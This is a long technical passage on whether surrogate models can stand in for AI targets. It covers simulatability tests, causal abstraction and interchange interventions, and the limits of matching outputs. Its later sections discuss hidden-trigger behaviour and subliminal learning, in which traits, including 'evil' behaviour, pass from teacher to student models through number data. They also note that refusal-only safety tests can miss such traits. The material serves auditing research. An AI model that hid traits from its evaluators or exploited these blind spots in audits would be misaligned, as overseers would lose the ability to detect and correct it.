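A predictor can score well by doing the target's task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ConSim tests with newer models and more kinds of explanation. A predictor given only the task description and the real class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Explanations usually added little, and their content hardly seemed to matter. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method counted a concept described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" in favour of "dentist", while another counted "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" against it. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

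Testers can correct for a predictor solving the task itself by comparing it with one that has no explanation, but if both do well, there is little gain left to measure. Testers therefore also need inputs on which solving the task gives the wrong prediction. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target's errors, and Hase and Potts kept only altered questions on which the target and the predictor disagreed about the right answer. Telling the predictor to imitate the target isn't enough, since this generally lowered its score in the replication.

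Anonymous labels also stop the predictor from classifying the biographies directly, but they make it easier for an explanation to leak the answer. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately useless explanation that used the class names as concepts. It linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", which reveals what the label means but not how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including a baseline like this in any test with anonymous labels, because a method that can't beat it may get its score from leakage.

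In 2020, Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different control for free-text explanations. They checked whether a predictor could identify the target's output from the explanation alone. They then calculated the gain in prediction accuracy separately for explanations that revealed the output and those that didn't, and averaged the two.

A third problem is that the predictor may share the target's tendencies, including its mistakes. In the replication, the target had got half the test inputs wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.5. To score 0.7, it had to match at least 40% of the target's errors without seeing any of the target's predictions. Some of those apparent errors may be faulty labels in the dataset, but the predictor and target may also tend to give the same wrong answers.

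Using predictors from several model families other than the target's reduces this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did this when it compared models' own explanations with those of outsiders. But different families can still share habits. Three of the four predictors in the replication, each from a different company, agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Another control is to swap the explanations of two targets that behave differently. The swap should make a predictor less accurate if it uses the explanation, but should have little effect on its accuracy if it relies on its own habits.

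### Theory, simulation or both

An explanation is information about the target, so a prediction that depends on it is information-based. By this standard, a predictor that improves because of an explanation is applying a theory of the target, even if the theory is one sentence long. The explanation doesn't have to come from the target, which fits the finding that outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as the target's own.

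The gain, which is the predictor's score with the explanation minus its score without it, mainly measures what the explanation contributes. A predictor that matches the target by answering the question itself can do so without the explanation, so the subtraction removes that success. This applies whether the two systems work alike or only know the same facts, and a high gain is therefore not evidence of simulation.

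Most explanations are incomplete, so the predictor has to fill in the rest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats an example from a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The predictor then has to work out how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation tells the predictor to compare weights, but not what a dollar bill weighs, so the predictor has to use its own knowledge. This still isn't simulation by Fisher's definition, because the two models only need to know the same fact. Similarly, when GPT-4 predicted a neuron's behaviour from the description "references to money", it used its own knowledge to recognise such references and didn't need a similar neuron.

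A predictor may have to simulate the target when applying an explanation requires a judgement rather than a fact it can look up. Suppose a model chooses between two birthday cards and explains that it always picks the funnier one. To predict its choice between two new cards, a second model applies this rule, which is a piece of theory, and then has to decide which card is funnier. It uses its own judgement of humour and attributes the result to the target. If the prediction succeeds because the two models judge humour in similar ways, this step is a simulation by Fisher's definition. It is also offline, because the second model isn't choosing a card for anyone.

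A tester could separate the two contributions by changing one at a time. If the tester changes the explanation to say, falsely, that the target picks the more serious card, a predictor that relies on the rule will start choosing the wrong cards. The tester could instead keep the true explanation and use a predictor with a different sense of humour, which changes only the simulated step. If accuracy then drops even though the new predictor understands the explanation equally well, that would suggest the first predictor relied on its similarity to the target.

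## Testing whether two systems work the same way inside

Computer scientists define exactly when one system simulates another, and two systems with equal outputs don't always meet the definition. It applies to transition systems, which consist of states and labelled moves between them. A customer-service agent, for example, might be idle until it makes the move "open a case", which takes it to a state where it can make other moves.

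The University of Cambridge's *Topics in Concurrency* (2004) defines simulation for processes written in a small formal language. A simulation is a set S of pairs of states such that, for every pair (p, q) in S and every label a, if p has a move labelled a to some state p′, then q has a move labelled a to some state q′, and (p′, q′) is also in S. The second system simulates the first if such a set contains the pair of their starting states. The second system can then match any move the first makes, and can keep doing so from the resulting states.

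Suppose agent A opens a case and can then either refund the customer or refuse. Agent B has two moves labelled "open a case". One leads to a state in which it can only refund, and the other to a state in which it can only refuse. Both agents produce the same sequences, "open, refund" and "open, refuse". A simulates B, but B doesn't simulate A. When A opens a case, B has to match this with one of its two moves. If B takes the move that leads to a refund, it can't match A when A refuses. If it takes the other, it can't match A when A refunds.

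The RWTH Aachen lecture slides *Strong Bisimulation* (2017) note that systems with the same sequences of actions can differ in whether they get stuck. If the payment system fails just after the case opens, A can still refuse, but B may be stuck in the state where its only move is a refund.

The example works only because B has two moves with the same label. In a deterministic system, the current state and the label fix the next state. Lecture notes from the University of Minho state that two such systems can match each other's moves if they have the same sequences of labels. A language model at temperature 0 is nearly deterministic. For such a system, this kind of simulation only requires giving the same responses to every sequence of inputs, even if the intermediate results differ. Comparing intermediate results requires access to both systems' internals.

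### Swapping a stored value

The theory of causal abstraction compares systems by what happens when somebody changes them. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others. An intervention overrides one of these rules and sets the variable to a chosen value, after which the other rules run as usual. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system if the two correspond under interventions as well as in normal operation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

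τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the detailed system, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on H. The function τ translates the states of L into states of H. Intervening on the system and translating the result must therefore give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the model. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the model also has its own separate group of parts in the system.

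Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test for this with interchange interventions, which take the new value from another run of the same system. To compare a target and a surrogate that each store one intermediate result, a tester would:

1. Run both systems on a base input and record their outputs.
2. Run both on a source input and record the value each one stores.
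3. Run both on the base input again, but overwrite each system's stored value with the one it had for the source input, and let the rest of the calculation continue.
4. Compare the two outputs from step 3.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. A version that keeps only the last digit of each sum (addition modulo 10) shows how two systems can give identical answers and still fail the test. The target computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b, while the surrogate computes a + (b + c) and stores b + c. They give the same answer for all 1,000 triples of digits. The table shows the test with base input (2, 3, 4) and source input (5, 1, 4).

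| | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for the base input | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Output for the base input | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Stored value for the source input | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Output for the source input | 6 + 4 → 0 | 5 + 5 → 0 |
| Output for the base input with the source's stored value | 6 + 4 → 0 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

Over all pairs of base and source inputs, the two outputs in the last row agree 10% of the time, as often as random digits would.

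The surrogate might still hold a + b in another variable, so a tester should check the rest. A variable holding a + b would change when either a or b changes alone, and wouldn't change with c. No single variable in the surrogate behaves this way, because its stored value changes with c and ignores a, each input carries only one digit, and the output depends on all three. Yet each adder simulates the other by the transition-system definition, because both are deterministic and they always give the same answer.

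The test also differs from probing, a common method that trains a small classifier, or probe, to recover some quantity from a network's internal values. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe recovers information that has no effect on the output. The test would show this, because swapping that information between runs would leave the output unchanged.

The main experiment used sentence pairs with complicated combinations of "every", "no" and "not". A known step-by-step algorithm had correctly labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT got 88% right on the hardest version, and a network of an older type got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model had partly acquired the algorithm's causal structure, while the other network had acquired none.

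### Finding a variable in a neural network

The adders have one labelled place for each intermediate result. Neural networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers have to find where a variable is stored before they can swap its value.

Distributed alignment search changes the coordinates used to describe a layer before swapping values. If a network represents a quantity as the sum of two neurons' activations, for instance, swapping either neuron's activation alone does not isolate that quantity, but rotated coordinates can have one axis that follows the sum. The method learns a rotation from many pairs of inputs, adjusting it until swapping values along the chosen axes changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this kind of swap, called a distributed interchange intervention, for any reversible change of variables.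 The tester translates the system into the new variables, makes the swap and translates back.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ, or whether one matches and the other differs. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no group of neurons in the network that stored either result separately, and had to rotate the coordinates of a layer to find them.

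Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness. A tester could compare a surrogate with a target by measuring how well each fits the same algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to give a network the causal structure of a chosen model. A developer might use the same approach to build a surrogate with the structure found in a target.

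### Simulation for an observer

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, uses causal abstraction to define simulation itself. A system L is a "causal abstractive simulation" of a system R for an observer O if O's model of R is a causal abstraction of L. Formally,

M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the probability distribution over R's states that the observer's model predicts. The right side is the distribution of what L produces, after the observer translates it into states of R. Because exact equality is rare, Simmons also defines an approximate version, which requires the distance between the two distributions to be below a chosen limit.

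In the worked example, a language model simulates a fair coin. The observer expects heads half the time, uses one of three prompts such as "flip a coin", and counts the outputs "Heads" and "Tails". Suppose the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the software samples from these probabilities, the total-variation distance from a fair coin is about 0.01. If it always takes the most probable token, the model answers "Heads" every time and the distance is 0.5. A different model might answer "H" or "T" with equal probability. That model fails to simulate the coin for an observer who counts only the full words, but succeeds for one who also accepts the letters.

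Simmons holds that simulation is, for practical purposes, relative to an observer, and cites researchers' disagreement about whether language models simulate people. That disagreement is weak evidence, since people also disagree about facts that don't depend on an observer. The definition gives a better reason, because whether something counts as a simulation depends on the observer's model of R and how the observer translates L's outputs. Once someone has stated both, whether the equation holds is not a matter of opinion.

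The definition compares the simulator with what the observer believes about R, and those beliefs may be false. If an auditor wrongly thinks that a target refuses half of all requests, a surrogate that refuses half of them can simulate the target for that auditor. Anyone who wants to predict the target correctly also has to check the auditor's beliefs against it.

Simmons distinguishes simulation from implementation. Both require consistent causal structures, but implementation is a relation between two systems, while simulation also involves an observer. Simmons assumes the two differ, citing earlier writers such as John Searle, who remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A program that implements addition, by contrast, does add. An exact copy of an AI model implements the same algorithm as the original, even if nobody observes it. It counts as a simulation in Simmons's sense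 only if there is also an observer with a model of the original and a way to interpret the copy's outputs.

The coin example leaves out interventions, so it tests only the distribution of outputs, which is a form of fidelity. The full definition includes interventions on R, but the observer passes them on through the inputs to L. An observer using a language model as a surrogate for the target adder might write in the prompt that the stored sum is now 6. The model could then work out the right answer from that sentence without containing any stored sum. For a language model, the variables that must match are its output tokens, so Simmons's definition requires less similarity in internal structure than an interchange intervention does.

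### Several algorithms for one network

Even when researchers can change a system's internal values, more than one algorithm may fit it. Both modulo-10 adders fit a causal model that has no intermediate variables and just sets the output to the last digit of a + b + c, although the two adders store different things. Researchers who claim that two systems have the same causal structure therefore have to specify the level of detail. Fisher's concrete similarity is meant to exclude likeness that exists only under such a general description.

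The problem remains even when the algorithms are equally detailed. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit several circuits (parts of a network that researchers identify as driving its behaviour on a task). Finding one algorithm that fits both a target and a surrogate therefore does not prove that it is the only correct description of either.

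*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a way to compare how two networks work without having to name the algorithm either one uses. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this for two networks, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task. They then check whether each network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The congruity score is 1 if the comparison favours neither, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

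Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They hand-coded six ways to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 networks for each. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its members. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same. Networks that used the same method had high congruity, while congruity between sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01. Congruity among the four sorting methods averaged 0.43, which suggests that the score also reflects partial similarity.

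They then compared real language models on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. Models of very different sizes in the same family were often congruent, so researchers might be able to study a small model and apply the findings to a larger one.

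The method still requires someone to find out which parts of each network matter before making the variants. It also relies on how similar the networks' internal values are, and doesn't test whether swapping a value in one network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the other.

### Mappings that are too flexible

An interchange intervention on a network depends on the mapping between its internal values and the algorithm's variables. With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, a tester can make the modulo-10 surrogate pass. The surrogate stores t = b + c, so t + a − c always equals a + b. The tester can treat t + a − c as a variable and set it to 6, the source's value of a + b, by changing t to 6 − 2 + 4 = 8. The surrogate then outputs the last digit of 2 + 8, which is 0, as the target did. The same method works for every pair of inputs.

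Under this mapping the surrogate fits the target's algorithm exactly. But the tester had to calculate the new t from a and c as well as from the source, so part of the agreement comes from the tester's arithmetic. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example with a logic circuit, and acknowledge that people may feel strongly that such a circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make almost any algorithm fit. Their theorem has five conditions:

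- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.
- For each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers for the task.

If these conditions hold, and the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer, then any algorithm for the task passes the interchange test on that network. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, or whether two networks use the same one.

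The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to match untrained Pythia models, with random weights, to an algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% at every model size. The mapping was itself a neural network, and it evidently supplied the structure that the untrained model lacked. In the task of comparing two pairs, a small network with random weights scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

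One restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Under this restriction, the largest Pythia model tested came close to a perfect score on the name task only once it was fully trained, and the score rose roughly in line with its ability to do the task. The restriction also has some independent support, since many studies have found useful information in linear form. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small networks. A tester who allows only linear mappings might therefore miss a real similarity, but allowing every mapping will produce false ones. Sutter and colleagues call this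 a dilemma because they know of no principled way to choose between a simpler mapping and a more accurate one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still define implementation in this permissive way, because even a complicated mapping gives control over the system in principle. They argue that a good explanation should also predict successfully in new situations. For example, a model might decide whether a price lies between two others by comparing it with each of them. If researchers identify the internal variables for these comparisons using prices in one currency, the same variables should play the same role with prices in another. They cite research by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

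Sutter and colleagues also say that their theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs, and they describe the mappings in its proof as extreme overfitting. Yet in their experiments, the learned mappings succeeded on held-out test examples. Those examples were of the same type as the training data, so a convincing test needs new kinds of input. Running the same search on an untrained network is also a useful control, because a score that random weights can match is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

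### Pathways the network doesn't use

A linear mapping can also give a false match. Suppose the modulo-10 surrogate writes a + b to a memory cell that it never reads. Overwriting this cell alone doesn't change the output, so the surrogate correctly fails the basic test. But a tester might choose coordinates that link the cell to t, so that raising one by 1 raises the other by 1. Replacing the base's 5 with the source's 6 then also changes t from 7 to 8, and the output becomes 0. The surrogate passes for all pairs of inputs, although its normal calculation doesn't use the cell.

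*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. It arises when one direction in a network's internal space separates two kinds of input, and moving the internal values along another direction changes the output, for instance from "is" to "are". A mapping can link the two directions so that a swap carries information from the first to the second, even if the network never does so itself. The paper proves that an invertible linear mapping can do this whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough, with a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

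To demonstrate it, the researchers invented a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "feature" in Pythia-1B that seemed to implement this rule.

The second experiment tested a more plausible algorithm, in which the model adds numbers by carrying, as people do when they add 27 and 64 and carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A published benchmark had suggested that models may store a similar carry. If they do, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible mapping produced the right changes with high accuracy. The researchers then removed the two dimensions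 the mapping used. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Removing a variable that the model needed for carrying should have lowered accuracy far more. The paper cautions that networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't rely on this variable to carry.

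Removal works as a check only when the model can already do the task. A second check is to move the internal values to many points in the space the mapping uses and record the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the normal prompts all lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the swaps pushed them out of it in a different direction from the one that separated the prompts. The researchers could even use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. Testing a few nonsensical algorithms in this way is a good control, because a mapping that also fits them provides little support for the sensible one.

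Researchers disagree about when such a pathway is spurious. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described related illusions that use directions with no effect on a network's output, and argued that these illusions misrepresent the network. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't wrong in itself, because a real variable in an early layer may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* objects because the two directions are causally unrelated, even if each does something useful. This is a better criterion, but the paper gives only sufficient conditions for two directions to be unrelated. Verb number and gender are clearly unrelated, but the case may be less clear for two closely related quantities in arithmetic.

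### How much similarity the tests can measure

A tester can fully measure the concrete similarity of the two adders at the level of their stored variables by listing every variable and trying every swap, and can conclude that the adders calculate the same sum in different ways. For neural networks, an accuracy of 95% applies only to a particular network, algorithm, class of mappings and set of inputs, and changing any of these might change the score. Two networks could closely match in how they track names but differ in how they add.

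A match is much better evidence than a high score alone if researchers fixed the mapping on earlier data and the mapping still works on new kinds of input. The evidence is stronger still if an untrained network fails the same test and removing the variable damages the behaviour. For a surrogate, both systems have to pass with the same algorithm and equally restricted mappings. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the surrogate may lack the variable, the search may have been poor, or the surrogate may represent the variable in a form the mappings can't express.

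Most of these experiments use small tasks for which researchers could write down an algorithm in advance. Nobody has such an algorithm for tasks like deciding whether to refuse an ambiguous request. Sun and Toneva's method might help because it doesn't need one.

All these tests also need access to internal values, so outside researchers can't apply them to a closed target. They can instead change the prompt and check whether the target and a surrogate respond in the same way, as Chlenski and colleagues did by removing sentences. This can reveal a difference in what the models depend on, but it can't distinguish the two adders, which respond identically to every change in their inputs.

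## What matching outputs does not establish

Researchers who can't examine a target's internals may have no evidence about a surrogate except how often its outputs match the target's. Even if every recorded output matches, the two systems could still differ greatly.

### Rare disagreements

Suppose a surrogate matches its target on all of 3,000 test prompts. If the true mismatch rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate:

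(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 3,000 tests and no mismatches, the bound is 0.1%, or up to 10,000 mismatches in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a mismatch. A single mismatch raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates 30 times each, and the two systems agree on either all 30 versions of a template or none of them, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is 3%.

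Overall agreement barely reflects rare failures, such as leaks of private data, so a more informative test is to collect known leaks and count how many the surrogate reproduces. If it reproduces all of 300, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of leaks like those. But known failures are usually the ones that people noticed or knew how to search for, and undiscovered ones may be different.

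The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose 0.02% of a company's requests are in Welsh, and the surrogate gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 55% chance of containing no Welsh at all, so the surrogate could pass with a perfect score. The bound of 0.1% would be correct, since the true mismatch rate is 0.02%. But if the company expands in Wales and Welsh requests rise to 5% of the total, the mismatch rate will be 5%, fifty times the bound.

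A target may have behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. Random tests are unlikely to include the trigger, and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that student models pick up such behaviour only weakly from a teacher's text.

### New conditions

The formulas that Ezaki and colleagues fitted to a language model did well on artificial inputs but less well on the arrangements that interacting agents produce.

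Earlier experiments found similar problems in surrogates made by simplifying the target itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to close 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, in the right order. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". They then simplified the part of each network that selects which earlier bracket to use, reducing its internal values to as few as four dimensions.

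The simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Another simplification, which forced the network to look at only one earlier bracket, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A surrogate can therefore perform either worse or better than its target on new inputs.

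Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. In one network, simplifying a single component reduced agreement with the original on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in another language.

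One possible reason is that simplification keeps whatever varies most in a network's internal values, which may not be what matters on unusual inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its values varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four directions to identify the hard one better than chance.

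Separately trained models can score alike on one test and very differently on another. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported training 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random elements of the training. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" (it doesn't), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so the lowest- and highest-scoring models must have disagreed on about two thirds of these questions.

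These networks were much smaller than current language models, so the gaps in current models may be larger or smaller. Testers should still compare the two systems on new languages or longer tasks before the target starts handling them.

### Hidden traits

A student model can also acquire traits from its teacher that are unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained another copy of the same model on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more often. They called this effect subliminal learning.

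van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that says it loves a particular animal.
2. Have it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
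4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on these, without the teacher's instructions.
5. Ask the student neutral questions about its preferences.

Training on numbers might change a model's preferences even if the teacher has no special trait. The researchers therefore trained a control student on numbers the same model generated without the instructions, and compared the two students.

When a Qwen teacher had instructions to love Donald Trump, the student trained on its numbers named him in about 78% of responses, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed much, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control's.

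Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

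δ = α JᵀJΔ

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = α‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, then to a first approximation the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. This is not guaranteed when they start from different weights, because the student's outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons other than that change.

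*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with images of digits, in which the network has some extra outputs that the teacher's training does not target. The teacher learns to recognise digits, which also changes the extra outputs because they depend on the same internal layers as the digit outputs. The student then learns to copy only the extra outputs on images of random noise, and it gains some ability to recognise digits without seeing any.

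*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the argument about shared weights covers a single training step and doesn't guarantee that later steps will have the same effect. The argument also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has its trait only because of a prompt, since a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identified one direction in the teacher's activations that carried the trait. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student.

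### Surrogates of different origin

Subliminal learning is much weaker when the student and teacher come from different model families. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. To make transfer across families easier, they trained each student on the 10,000 of 40,000 sequences that its own probabilities associated most strongly with the trait. Students of an owl-loving teacher named owls 7% to 29% of the time when the teacher was from their own family, but only about 1% to 2% of the time when it was from another. Yet the students correctly predicted at least 96% of the tokens in their training sequences, so learning a teacher's outputs almost perfectly was not enough to give a student the teacher's trait.

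Researchers disagree about whether a teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the student needs to share the random structure that connects the trait to the numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer without shared starting weights in 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They tried many training settings and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did.

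| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Every row has far more such runs than chance would produce, so the effect can occur without shared starting weights. It is usually small, with some exceptions. The largest increase when teacher and student shared neither was 61.1 points.

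Larger datasets can strengthen weak traces of a teacher model's traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as GPT, removed all model names from its data, and trained a Gemma student on the result. With 100,000 examples, GPT became the student's most favoured identity. Four other identities also transferred with 100,000 examples or fewer. The researchers conclude that using a student from a different model family does not reliably prevent this transfer.

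The training method may matter too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest when this addition was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

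Tests can miss an acquired trait if their conditions differ from those in training. One student trained by Nief and colleagues named wolves in 50.4% of its responses with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Dong and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher instructed to be evil. AI judges rated 33.7% of the student's answers to open-ended questions unsafe, compared with 2.0% for the control. However, its tendency to begin responses to harmful requests with a refusal was almost unchanged. Testers who compared this student with the control only on refusals would probably have concluded that they were equally safe.

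A surrogate that shares a base model with its target may also share traits that nobody has tested for. That can make it more useful, although the results with Ministral show that a shared base does not guarantee this. A surrogate with a different origin is more likely to lack these traits, even if it closely matches the target's ordinary outputs. If auditors find no hidden preference in an open model, they learn very little about whether a closed target has one.

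### Prediction after further training

Two models with similar outputs may also react differently to the same training. For example, a company might plan to fine-tune its model on data written by another copy of that model, and first test the data on an open model from a different family. The open model could show no ill effects, while the company's model picks up a trait from the copy.

A small trial on the right model can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues trained students on data from teachers with 16 different favourite animals. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite rose more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. Earlier versions of a target are not safe substitutes either. Tang and colleagues found that the abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference develop separately during training, so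 a version that passes on preferences well may still be poor at acquiring them.

The most reliable test is to make the planned change to a copy of the target, using the same data and settings, and see what happens. Outside researchers without access to a copy can at least check whether the surrogate correctly predicted the effects of earlier changes. Agreement before the change isn't enough, since the two modulo-10 adders also agreed until somebody replaced a stored value.

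### Explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to using simple surrogates to explain complex models that make high-stakes decisions. She argued that such a surrogate can't match the original perfectly, because if it did, people could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and people affected by a decision may not know whether their case is in that 10%. Even when the outputs agree, the surrogate may rely on different features from the original.

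One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and found that race still helped predict them after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that this doesn't show COMPAS itself depends on race in this way, because its formula may use age in a way the simple model couldn't represent. Suppose the real score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 25 and then levels off. A straight-line surrogate will underestimate the scores of the youngest defendants. If one racial group is younger on average, the surrogate can reduce its error by adding points for race, even if COMPAS never uses race.

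Rudin recommended using models simple enough to understand directly, and argued that they are often just as accurate as complex ones. This avoids the problem for a court or bank choosing a new system, but it doesn't help someone who has to understand a large language model already in use.

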